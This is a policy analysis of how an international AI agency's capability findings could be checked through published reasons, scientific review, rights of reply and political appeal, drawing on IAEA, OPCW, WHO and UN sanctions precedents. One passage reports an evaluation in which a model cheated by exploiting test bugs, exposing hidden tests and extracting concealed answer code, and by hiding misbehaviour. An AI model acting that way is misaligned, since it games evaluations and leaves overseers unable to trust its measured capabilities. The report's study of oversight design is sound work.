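# Checks on an International AI Agency's Capability Findings: Published Reasons, Scientific Review, Reply and Appeal

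## What a secretariat capability finding is and why states may distrust it

A capability finding is a secretariat's formal conclusion that an AI system can, or cannot, do something that matters under an international agreement, such as carrying out AI research without human help. The secretariat is an international organisation's permanent professional staff, who do the daily work of inspecting, measuring and reporting under a director-general. It is usually separate from the organisation's political body (a board, council or conference), in which diplomats representing governments meet a few times a year and decide by vote or consensus.

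No international agency makes such findings today. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) recounts that several scholars and public figures, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, have pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for an agency that might. If that agency's findings led to restrictions, a company could lose its product and a state part of its technological lead because of a technical judgment by staff. Four checks could make that power easier to accept: published reasons, independent scientific review, a right of reply for the system's developer and the assessed state (the one whose conduct, facilities or companies the finding concerns), and appeal to a political body. All four have roots in global administrative law, the rules and practices that govern how international bodies carry out administration.

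Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on the nuclear comparison and listed the usual objections to it: AI is digital and hard to detect, has uses across the economy, and develops fast and unpredictably. She defends the comparison partly because mismatches between the two fields are informative. That reasoning applies here, because the institutions are more alike than the things they measure.

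### Who finds the facts and who decides

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Article VII of its Statute bars staff from taking instructions from outside the agency. Under Article XII.C, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 states that decides most questions by simple majority. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports the case to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. However, Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, notes that member states have never tried to agree on a definition of non-compliance, and that the Board has not always reported clear cases to the Security Council. The staff base their own conclusions on a roughly annual evaluation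 of each state. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, says they compare the state's declarations with the agency's own inspection data and with other material, such as open sources and tips from other governments.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a Conference of all member states, an Executive Council of 41 members and a Technical Secretariat. The Secretariat assists the other two bodies and carries out verification, according to the National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention's *Technical Secretariat*, an Indian government page. Since a Conference decision in June 2018, its staff have also named the perpetrators of chemical attacks. In January the OPCW (2026) released the fifth report of its Investigation and Identification Team, on a 2016 attack at Kafr Zeita in Syria. According to a summary by the European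 Union's diplomatic service, EEAS's *Syria* (2026), the team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder, injuring 35 named people. Such a finding does not itself impose a penalty. When an earlier report blamed the Syrian air force for a chlorine attack in Douma, Director-General Fernando Arias said that the facts were now known and that action was up to the international community, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. Member states had already suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stricter measures in the Security Council.

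At the World Health Organization (WHO), the Director-General both assesses whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern and makes the formal decision. This power comes from the International Health Regulations, the treaty on the cross-border spread of disease. The Director-General consults the state where the outbreak is happening and hears an Emergency Committee of outside experts, whose advice is not binding. Member states all sit in the World Health Assembly, which sets policy with the help of a smaller Executive Board that prepares its work, but they do not vote on whether an outbreak is an emergency. The recommendations that follow, for instance on travel or surveillance, do not bind them.

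Across the three agencies, staff have the most freedom to issue findings when those findings have the fewest consequences. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes an AI agency whose staff could halt a training run. Such an agency would combine strong power to make findings with the power to impose restrictions immediately.

### Why a capability finding needs judgment

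A nuclear inspector's basic result is a quantity. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces the early-1970s model for the agreements under which non-nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspection. Under paragraph 30 of that model, the technical conclusion is a statement of how much material is unaccounted for in each accounting area over a given period, with the limits of accuracy. Two competent teams should agree within those limits. AI testers have no comparable quantity to measure. They have to choose tasks, decide how much prompting, tooling and effort to put into bringing out what the system can do (specialists call this elicitation), score the attempts, and compare the score with some threshold.

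Scoring decided the result of an evaluation in June 2026, though it sounds like the most clerical of these choices. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, at a higher rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same test software. In one case Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to expose hidden tests, and in another it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules for scoring such attempts.

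| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The model and its attempts are the same in every row. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that under the standard rule, Sol ranks roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. Under the most generous rule, Sol's horizon is nearly seven working weeks.

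It is not obvious which rule a secretariat should adopt. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether Sol can do the work as set. But if the question is whether a model can defeat restrictions on a computer system, a successful exploit is evidence that it can, and the standard rule excludes that evidence. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The inference is reasonable and may well be correct, but it depends partly on figures from the company under test, and the time-horizon measurement alone could not have supported it. A secretariat that reasoned in the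 same way would have to defend its reasoning as well as its data.

Elicitation can change a score just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports results for OpenAI's newest model with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. Astra's best score with it was 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for the model, which carry hidden reasoning over from one request to the next and condense long conversations. Astra's best score with this harness was 99.9%, and the run cost less, at about $18,800 compared with $26,100. Scores in the Standard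 harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning effort setting, but the setting made little difference in the Provider Adapter harness, where Astra scored 96.7% with effort set to "none".

In ARC Prize's view, the two harnesses measure different things. One compares models under identical minimal conditions, and the other shows how well a model performs with the features its provider built for it. A finding that ranks one country's models against another's needs the first, while a finding about danger would seem to need the second, since a capable user will have the better tools. If an agreement named only the benchmark, staff would choose the harness, and that choice might decide the outcome.

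The tested task also differs from the capability that the agreement covers. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It says that its games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike the real world. For a secretariat, this problem would be hardest when assessing the most serious dangers. Nobody will let a model attack a working power grid to find out whether it can, so staff would test something safer and infer from the results whether the model could attack a real grid.

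Suppose, as an illustration, that an agreement restricted systems with a time horizon above 24 hours. Sol falls below that limit under METR's standard rule and above it under the other two, and even the standard rule's interval of 5 to 40 hours includes the limit. Staff would need a standard of proof, which sets how sure they must be before they state a finding. The OPCW's investigators use "reasonable grounds". Staff would also need to know who bears the burden of proof. Paragraph 19 of the model nuclear agreement allows the Board to act when it finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no diversion has taken place, so nobody has to prove diversion. The equivalent for AI would be a finding that staff cannot exclude a dangerous capability. On METR's numbers, Sol would be restricted under such a rule but not under one that required positive proof.

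### Why fixed numbers do not remove the judgment

An alternative to judging capability directly is to regulate something countable, usually the amount of computation used in training. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Such thresholds are easy to apply and hard to dispute, which is an advantage for an international agency, but they still require judgment. Someone has to choose the number, decide which computation counts towards it, and revise it as training methods improve. The Act also allows a developer to argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and officials must then assess the argument. The amount of computation is also only loosely related to what a system can do, as Astra's results of 62.7% and 99.9% with the same training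 show.

The IAEA still has this difficulty after decades of working with numbers. Under its model agreement, it aims to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. In 2004 it emerged that South Korea had carried out unreported nuclear experiments. The Director General told the Board that the quantities had not been significant, but that given the nature of the activities the failure to report them was "a matter of serious concern". Specialists also disagree on how many breaches there have been. Findlay counted eight significant non-compliance cases up to 2016, while VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six.

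### What states fear

A government with an AI industry would view some capability findings as the tested company's home state and others as a rival of the company's home state, sometimes in the same week.

A government would fear a false alarm about one of its own companies. A finding that halts the company leaves foreign competitors free to continue, and the company cannot recover the lost months if later tests clear the model. The government may also suspect that someone wanted that result. Accused states routinely allege this. Syria dismissed one OPCW report as resting on "fabricated allegations", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Moscow, Damascus Reject OPCW Accusations on Chemical Weapons Attacks*. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted by 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council, and Tehran rejected the legal basis of the decision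 (bne IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against, and Iran's mission called the text a "political resolution" (The Express Tribune, 2026). Such complaints are weak evidence that a finding was wrong, since a guilty state would make them too, but an agency with no procedure for assessing them cannot tell a sound complaint from a routine one.

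The government would also fear that the secretariat might miss a danger in a rival country's laboratory. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons under a convention with no inspection system, until defectors exposed the programme. Having inspectors does not guarantee detection either. The IAEA had them, but an Iranian opposition group publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. A model is easier to hide than an enrichment plant. A developer could also show inspectors a weaker version, or leave out the tools that make the system dangerous. The gap between Astra's two scores indicates how much the tools alone can affect capability.

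Measures that reduce one of these fears tend to increase the other. A higher standard of proof spares more harmless systems but also lets more dangerous ones through. Long reviews have the same effect if a finding has no force until the review ends. A government that wants long reviews and generous appeals for its own companies also has to accept them for its rival's companies.

### Four kinds of error and the checks that answer them

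Staff may measure wrongly, for example because a test leaks its answers or a model runs with the wrong settings. If METR's staff had overlooked Sol's exploits, they would have calculated a time horizon of over 270 hours and might have believed it. An independent laboratory can catch such errors by re-testing the model, but it must be free to change the set-up, because an exact repeat would reproduce the fault. The developer's right of reply also helps, since its engineers know how the system ought to run. However, a company that fears restriction will dispute a high score and has little reason to report that a score is too low.

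A conclusion can also be wrong even when the numbers behind it are right. After Astra's launch, people widely compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both scores were genuine, but Astra's came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains the difference and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. Re-testing would have confirmed both scores without correcting the mistake. Errors of inference need expert panel review, in which outside scientists examine the method and reasoning but need not repeat the test. They can only examine steps that the secretariat has written down, so this check depends on published reasoning.

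Bias and outside pressure are harder to detect. In 2003, by Findlay's account, the United States pressed the IAEA secretariat to use the word "non-compliance" about Iran, hoping to trigger a referral to the Security Council. France, Germany and the United Kingdom were seeking a negotiated settlement and preferred to avoid such a finding. Director General Mohamed ElBaradei consulted the agency's lawyers, who advised that the choice of word was his and that "breach" meant the same thing, and he then wrote of breaches. An outsider cannot easily tell whether he chose the word independently or to accommodate some states. Iran's ambassador later made remarks that some observers took to imply that ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, had a hidden agenda in giving the Board an extensive overview of North Korea's nuclear programme (Carnegie Endowment, 2011).

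Developers could also put pressure on an AI agency. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Published reasons are the main defence against bias, because readers can see when a conclusion goes further than the evidence. A review panel helps if neither the director-general nor any single government picks its members. Appeal to a political body offers little protection, because the governments that hear the appeal may be the ones that applied the pressure.

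Finally, a finding can be accurate, well reasoned and honest but concern something that states never authorised the staff to judge. Lawyers have argued for years over whether the IAEA may look in Iran beyond the material that Iran has declared. Arms Control Law's *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013) pointed to a footnote in which the agency defended its wider reading by citing its Board's confirmation of it on numerous occasions since 1992. An AI secretariat could exceed its mandate without noticing. METR set out to measure capability, but it also recorded that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. Those are propensities, or things a system tends to do. If an agreement covered only capabilities, a secretariat that based a restriction on propensities would exceed its mandate, even if its concern was sensible. The assessed state can object in its reply, but scientists have no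 special authority to settle the question. The states that wrote the mandate do, so this is the error that an appeal to a political body is best suited to correct. However, a majority with an interest in the case may stretch the mandate to fit the finding.

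## Global administrative law and where the four checks come from

In most countries, if a ministry withdraws a pharmacy's licence, administrative law usually allows the owner to put her case, obtain a written explanation and ask a court to review the decision. Published reasons and the right of reply come almost directly from this body of law. Independent scientific review is loosely comparable to court review of an agency's decisions, and appeal to a political body is loosely comparable to supervision by ministers and parliaments. An international secretariat usually has no court above it, and its closest equivalent to a parliament is a body of diplomats.

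### Treating international decisions as administration

Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005) argued in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* that much of global governance is really administration. International bodies set standards, certify projects, decide who counts as a refugee and put countries on lists of offenders. Most national lawyers would recognise this as the kind of work government departments do, distinct from making treaties or settling disputes between states. These bodies should therefore meet comparable standards of transparency, participation, reasoned decision-making and legality, and their decisions should be open to effective review. The paper's examples include the IAEA, the supervision of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the WHO's assessments of health risks. A capability finding would fit this account of administration well, since staff would be applying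 a general rule to a particular party.

Kingsbury and colleagues think state control of these bodies is too weak to rely on, though a traditional international lawyer would consider it sufficient. Governments sign the treaty, send delegates to the board, and answer to their own voters and courts. But some bodies are so independent in practice that calling them agents of states is misleading, and governments that carry out international decisions often have little real freedom to depart from them.

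They also distinguish three purposes that such law could serve: keeping subordinate officials within the powers their superiors gave them, protecting the rights of those whom a decision affects, and making administration more democratic. Which purpose is realistic depends on the field. They describe arms control as traditionally "highly pluralist", meaning that states cooperate only where they agree and mostly handle implementation themselves. In such a field, states will readily support rules that keep officials within their mandate or protect states from overreach, but rules based on individual rights have much less support.

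An AI agency would probably begin in similar conditions, and some of the four checks would have firmer support than others. Appeal to a political body and a right of reply for the assessed state both serve states, the first by letting members control the agency's staff and the second by protecting the state under assessment. A developer's right of reply is harder to justify, because it gives a private company standing in a system that states built for themselves. Scientific review fits the legal tradition least well, because a court reviewing a regulator mainly asks whether it followed the law and a fair procedure, and often defers to it on the technical questions a scientific panel would examine.

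### Whether existing law would bind the agency

Kingsbury and colleagues doubt that the usual sources of international law can account for the practices they describe. Treaties seldom deal with administrative procedure, and those that do usually bind states rather than international organisations. Customary law grows mainly out of what states do, so the practice of secretariats contributes little to it. General principles of law require close agreement among the world's legal systems, and international lawyers have been slow to accept new principles.

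The authors consider reviving an older idea, *ius gentium*, under which norms could emerge from the practice of many kinds of bodies as well as from agreements among states. They concede that people would then disagree about whose practice counts and how much of it is needed to establish a rule. They present their results as preliminary and accept that it is reasonable to question whether "global administrative law" is a useful field.

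Human rights law can also affect international organisations through their member states. The European Court of Human Rights cannot hold most international organisations to the European Convention on Human Rights, because they are not parties to it. It has instead told states that are parties to make sure that any organisation they give powers to offers roughly equivalent protection. The court might therefore press European members of an AI agency to insist on fair procedures. Members elsewhere would not face this pressure, and even in Europe the doctrine sets only a minimum standard.

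The duty to give reasons is a good test of how much global administrative law exists, because almost everyone approves of it. National lawyers usually justify the duty in several ways. A court cannot review a decision properly without knowing why an official made it. An official who has to write out an argument may notice that it does not work. A person harmed by the decision deserves an explanation, and others can learn from it how the authority will treat them.

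These justifications call for different documents. A reviewer would need a record of the secretariat's test settings, failed runs and discarded data. A developer that wanted to know why it had lost might need two clear pages. Reasons meant to guide other companies must be published, whereas confidential documents could serve the first two purposes. If an agreement required only "reasons", staff could choose whichever purpose was easiest to serve.

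International judges and arbitrators have not settled on a common approach to the duty to give reasons for administrative decisions. Hepburn (2012), in *The Duty to Give Reasons for Administrative Decisions in International Law*, examined cases in world trade law, investment law and human rights law, and found that the case law was not yet extensive and formed no coherent picture. Judges and arbitrators agreed to some extent that the duty is desirable, but they justified it differently, with only limited consensus even within each area.

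Some of the cases he cites had very different outcomes. In *Meltex v Armenia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of freedom of expression after a licensing body refused a broadcaster without giving reasons. In *Genin v Estonia* (2001), an investment tribunal criticised how Estonia's central bank had withdrawn a commercial bank's licence but found no breach of the investment treaty.

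These disputes also concerned the conduct of national authorities, as did the 1998 *Shrimp/Turtle* case, the trade ruling that Kingsbury and colleagues treat as central to reasoned decision-making. The United States had restricted shrimp imports from countries that it judged to be doing too little to protect sea turtles. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body objected that exporting countries had no formal opportunity to be heard or to respond to the arguments against them. As with a capability finding, an authority judged another country's practices and commercial restrictions followed. But that authority was a national government answering to an international tribunal, and an AI agency would have no such tribunal unless its founders created one.

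Review within international organisations is strongest in employment disputes. Most organisations have procedures for disputes with their own staff, often before independent tribunals. In 2003 the International Labour Organization's tribunal upheld parts of a complaint by José Bustani, who had lost his post as director-general of the OPCW after confrontations with the United States over inspections. A dismissed head of an AI agency might therefore obtain a judgment more easily than a state that the agency had wrongly accused. The agency's founders could not count on general law to provide such review for states, so they would have to write each check into the treaty, including its deadlines and effects.

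### Whose interests the checks serve

Fair procedures can still produce lopsided results if only some parties can use them. Stewart (2014) argues in *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance* that global regulators systematically give more weight to powerful states and well-organised businesses than to weaker groups and vulnerable individuals. He calls this "disregard". It appears in particular decisions and in the overall pattern of regulation, where bodies that promote trade and investment are strong and those that protect social and environmental interests are often weak.

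Stewart attributes this more to structure than to bad faith. Specialised bodies pursue their own missions and look after their main sponsors, with no higher authority to correct them. Moving decisions from the national to the global level also shifts power to governments from legislatures and courts, which sometimes protect weaker groups.

He divides the possible remedies by the kind of influence they give. Decision rules determine who has a vote. Accountability mechanisms, in his strict sense, let an identifiable person or body demand an account from a decision-maker and impose a sanction or obtain some other remedy. A looser group of practices, including transparency, reason-giving and participation without a vote, can make decision-makers pay attention but cannot compel them.

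By that definition, published reasons and a right of reply would not make an AI secretariat accountable. Scientific review would do so only if the treaty obliged the secretariat to act on the reviewers' conclusions. A political body with power to overturn findings would make the secretariat accountable, but Stewart observes that members and funders dominate the supervisory and financial mechanisms in most important global bodies. An AI agency could easily reproduce this pattern. Governments that already had influence would then control the strongest check, and everyone else would have to rely on persuasion.

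A country with no AI industry may have hospitals that rely on a foreign model. It could lose the service because of a mistaken finding, or suffer an attack because the agency's staff missed a danger. It would not be the assessed state in either case, so a right of reply limited to the assessed state and the developer would not cover it. Stewart accepts that richer parties will always make more use of open procedures, but he still considers regular, public procedures vital to weaker ones. That seems right, because a government with few diplomatic connections has little hope of influencing a finding in private. This suggests that an AI agency should let other affected states submit comments.

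### Kadi and the UN sanctions list

The best-documented attempt to impose such checks on a security body began in October 2001, when the UN Security Council committee that ran sanctions against al-Qaida and the Taliban added Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list. The committee gave him no reasons and no hearing. Within days the European Union added his name to a regulation, which froze his assets in all its member states.

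At first, listed people had no procedure of their own for getting off the list. Three listed Swedish citizens of Somali descent challenged the EU's measures and failed to obtain provisional relief in 2002. Soon afterwards, as Kingsbury and colleagues recount, the committee removed two of them and created a general procedure for delisting requests, but an individual still had to persuade a government to present the request. Kingsbury and colleagues called the arrangement "highly problematic", though they thought it brought at least some reasoning and review into committees that regarded themselves as purely political.

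Kadi also went to the EU courts. In 2005 the lower court held that it could not review measures that carried out Security Council decisions, except against the few norms from which no state may depart. The Court of Justice reversed that ruling in September 2008. It held that an EU regulation must respect fundamental rights even when it implements a Security Council decision, though it claimed no authority over the Security Council itself.

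The judges accepted that a warning would have let Kadi move his money, so the EU could freeze his assets before hearing him. But nobody told him the case against him even after the freeze, so he could not defend himself and the court could not tell whether the listing was justified. The court annulled the regulation as it applied to him but left it in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

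The EU obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, considered his comments and kept him on the list. He sued again and won in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld the result in July 2013. The judges found most of the reasons specific enough for him to answer, but the EU had produced no evidence to support the allegations, which he denied in detail. The authorities had the burden of substantiating at least one reason that was strong enough to justify the listing by itself.

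The second judgment requires considerably more of officials than the first. A secretariat that sent a developer a clear summary and considered its reply would be doing what the EU did after 2008. Under the 2013 judgment, it would still lose if it could not support the summary with evidence.

Meanwhile the Security Council had changed its own procedure. In 2009 it created an Ombudsperson for the list, in response to complaints about due process, according to the Charity & Security Network, an advocacy group. The United Nations describes a process with several steps:

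1. A listed person or organisation applies directly to the Ombudsperson, whom the Secretary-General appoints.
2. The Ombudsperson gathers information from relevant states and organisations and discusses the case with the applicant.
3. The Ombudsperson sends the sanctions committee a report with the principal arguments and a recommendation.
4. The committee decides, and the Ombudsperson tells the applicant the result.

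Since 2011, a name has stayed on the list if the Ombudsperson recommends keeping it. If she or he recommends removal, the name comes off after a fixed period unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep it or the matter goes to the Security Council. As of early 2024, the committee had never overturned a recommendation. Kadi used this procedure, and the committee removed him in October 2012, eleven years after listing him and nine months before his final victory in court.

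The United Nations (2024) counted 102 cases that had gone through the office's full process to a committee decision. The committee had granted 71 requests and refused 31. By August 2018, it had granted 57 of 74 (United Nations, 2018). The success rate was therefore 77% up to that date but only 50% for the next 28 cases. Perhaps the early applicants included many whom the committee had listed on thin evidence in the years after 2001, though the totals alone are not enough to show this. The office is still in use. A UN notice in Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025) records a further removal in February 2025 after an Ombudsperson's report.

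### What would carry over to an AI agency

Kadi won because the UN relied on the EU to freeze his money, and the EU did so through a regulation that EU judges could annul. If an AI agency's findings took effect through national orders, courts in some countries could review those orders in the same way. The Bosnian Constitutional Court did something similar in 2000 when it reviewed a measure of the international High Representative in Bosnia. It did so because he had acted in place of a domestic official, even though the peace agreement gave him the final say on interpreting it.

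Relying on national courts would protect companies unevenly. A developer in a country with independent courts might have a restriction suspended while its rival in another country had to obey. The rival's government would see this as a loophole, and would be partly right. If the agency's own staff could halt a training run, as the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes, there might be no national order to challenge, and the legal immunity of international organisations could protect the staff from lawsuits.

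An agency that wants to keep its immunity has a reason to provide review. In *Waite and Kennedy v Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights allowed Germany to grant the European Space Agency immunity from a labour claim, partly because the applicants had other ways to pursue it. Kingsbury and colleagues point out that this approach puts pressure on organisations to create adequate procedures. An AI agency with a credible internal review would have a stronger case for asking national courts to uphold its immunity.

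The Ombudsperson's procedure would transfer to an AI agency more easily than the litigation would. The agency could appoint an independent reviewer, let the assessed state and the developer apply directly, and make the reviewer's recommendation stand unless the political body agreed to override it. This would prevent a hostile majority from keeping a restriction that the reviewer thought unfounded. But if the override required unanimity, any member, including the developer's home state, could keep a mistaken clearance in place. The outcome would then depend almost entirely on the reviewer's judgment and on who appointed the reviewer.

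The consequences of error also differ. A mistaken delisting frees one person's assets, and the committee can list him again. A developer that wrongly regained permission to release a model might publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and no later finding could recall the copies. A cautious treaty might therefore let a recommendation automatically lift some restrictions, such as a pause in a training run, but require a positive decision before an irreversible release.

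Delay is a further difficulty, because a developer could not recover the lost time, whereas Kadi got his property back after eleven years. The 2008 court's treatment of urgency also suits an AI agency. Officials may act first if a warning would defeat the purpose, but they must explain their decision and hear the other side soon afterwards.

### Objections to borrowing these norms

Kingsbury and colleagues acknowledge that their models come from Europe and America and developed alongside the liberal state. Governments in Asia or Africa might see a treaty full of hearings and appeals as another Western export, and an AI agency could hardly function if China, for example, saw its treaty that way. They reply that some justifications for these procedures do not depend on liberal ideas. Any government has an interest in keeping international staff within their mandate and in protecting its own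 rights as a state. Different legal traditions might also support the same procedure for different reasons.

The conduct of accused states lends this some support. When Tehran rejected the legal basis of the IAEA Board's decision in September 2026, it was asking what authority the Board had to make it, one of the most basic questions in administrative law. Tehran may have asked for tactical reasons, but it evidently expected other governments to understand the complaint. The reply is less convincing for a developer's rights, which are easier to defend to a sceptical government as a practical way of catching faulty tests.

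A more radical criticism is that procedure makes unjust power look respectable. If global institutions mainly serve rich countries, hearings and written reasons may stabilise those institutions without changing what they do. Kingsbury and colleagues call the charge of dominance "certainly plausible", and add that most current proposals would make institutions more accountable chiefly to Northern states, markets and populations. The World Bank's Inspection Panel, for example, hears complaints from people affected by a Bank project, but it can only report and recommend, not stop the project. Defenders answer that accountable institutions may give excluded groups a starting point for demanding more. Kingsbury and colleagues suspect that both sides are right in some way.

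The sanctions figures partly support the defenders, because 71 requests succeeded. But an applicant to the Ombudsperson can argue only that he does not belong on the list, not that the Security Council lacks the power to keep one. A developer could likewise receive a fair hearing under a capability threshold that its competitors' governments had written in their own interest. Procedural checks would not fix such a threshold, so states would have to address the problem when they negotiated the threshold and the rules for changing it.

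Security bodies have also resisted such checks, which matters because governments would probably treat advanced AI as a security question. In 2005, Kingsbury and colleagues reported that the Security Council had failed to create an independent body to review its sanctions decisions, and that national law often applies lower standards to security matters. They cited the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti's hypothesis that powerful states resist such checks unless they expect to benefit from them. The Council's later concession, the Ombudsperson, covers only the Islamic State and al-Qaida list. People on the Yemen list, for instance, must use a separate office, the Focal Point, under procedures that the Council revised in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Procedures for delisting*.

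Still, the Council created the Ombudsperson the year after a court in Europe had shown that implementation could fail without fairer procedures. Security bodies may accept checks when they depend on others to carry out their decisions. An AI agency would depend on the governments that host the leading developers and their data centres, so those governments could demand strong checks as a condition of joining. Countries without large AI companies would have much less to bargain with, and might have to rely on the leading states to demand checks as protection from one another.

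## Published reasoning, including when the evidence is secret

A secretariat has to explain both the general method it applies to everyone and its reasons for each finding. A developer that has lost its product needs the specific reasons so that it can answer them, and governments deciding whether to join need to know the method so that they can judge whether staff will treat their companies and their rivals' alike.

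### Explaining a method: the IAEA's state-level concept

Between 2012 and 2014, the IAEA learned how hard it can be to explain a method. For years its inspectors had planned their work mainly from the Safeguards Criteria, which many of them treated as a checklist. The criteria had 13 chapters, one for each type of nuclear facility or location (Mayhew, 2021, *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*). They set the frequency and scope of inspections for each type, so two countries with the same kind of reactor had much the same inspections. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 exposed a weakness in this approach, because inspectors had concentrated on what Iraq had declared.

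The state-level concept, a term the IAEA has used since 2004, means planning inspections around a country's nuclear activities as a whole. The Director General's first full report on it, the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), describes these steps:

1. Staff work out every technically plausible path by which the state could obtain material for a weapon, and rank the paths by importance.
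2. For each path, they decide what inspectors would need to detect.
3. They choose ways of detecting it and write them into a plan for the year.
4. They compare the results with everything else they know about the state, follow up inconsistencies and draw an annual conclusion.

For example, a country whose only facility is a reactor might secretly extract plutonium from its spent fuel. Staff would therefore look for signs of a hidden extraction plant, perhaps by taking environmental samples at research institutions.

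Six "state-specific factors" influence the plan: the type of agreement and the conclusion staff have already drawn, the state's nuclear industry and related technical capabilities, the quality of its own accounting system, which inspection measures are practical there, its cooperation with the agency, and the agency's experience in the country. Two countries with the same reactor may therefore receive different inspections. This lets the agency spend its limited budget where it matters most but gives staff more discretion.

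An AI agency would face a similar choice. It could give every model the same tests, which would be predictable and visibly fair, but developers could prepare for them. Or its staff could design separate tests for each developer, which would be harder to game but also harder to defend against a charge of bias.

No state seriously challenged the IAEA's state-level concept until June 2012. At that year's General Conference, Russia accused the Secretariat of deciding matters "behind closed doors". Rockwood, a senior lawyer at the IAEA until 2013, found this surprising in *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. She pointed out that Russia had supported earlier reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, did not have the kind of agreement that the concept mainly affected.

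Mayhew traces the quarrel to several causes. In 2011 the Board had found Syria non-compliant, based largely on American intelligence, and some delegations were unaware of or uncomfortable with the agency's use of such material. A 2010 speech by the head of the safeguards department had made a gradual development sound like a new policy. The Secretariat had described the concept in its annual reports but had not made it understood, because the reports were long and technical and many diplomatic missions in Vienna had one person covering many issues.

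*Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (Berdennikov, 2014) gives the fullest version of Russia's case. Under the old criteria, the amount and type of nuclear material and facilities determined the inspections, which left little room for politics. Berdennikov argued that if staff decided state by state, inspections could become a way to pressure some countries and reward the loyalty of others.

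Some other governments thought that judging a state's accounting system would count against developing countries, and one state feared losing a favourable conclusion it already had. At the 2014 General Conference, Brazil proposed a paragraph on the agency's duty to respect safeguards agreements. Algeria supported it and said that member states had widely expressed this concern, according to the IAEA record of the debate.

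The 2013 report, 11 pages long, answered these fears mostly by assertion. It said that staff assess the six factors objectively, do not use them to grade states and leave out political considerations. The report was poorly received. Mayhew recounts that one senior official told the Board the concept differed from an earlier scheme called integrated safeguards, while another said they were the same. The Board "took note" of the report, a response that implies neither approval nor disapproval.

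The Secretariat then invited written questions from all member states and held six technical meetings between January and July 2014. The IAEA's resulting *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) was over 60 pages long and far more specific. Under "cooperation", for instance, it said that staff consider whether a state's reports are complete and on time, whether inspectors get visas and access, and how the state responds to questions. It also listed what the agency owes in return, such as prompt statements of inspection results. A table showed which factors could influence each step of the work. The document said that the concept would create no new rights or obligations. It also described the internal checks, in which a group of staff evaluates each state, a director clears the group's report, and a departmental committee reviews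 it.

This version was much better received, including by some critics, and Berdennikov himself called it a significant step. The meetings may have achieved more than the text, since delegates could finally ask their questions. But the text had also improved in a way an AI agency could copy. It gave governments facts they could check, such as whether their own reports were late, instead of an uncheckable statement that a factor was objective.

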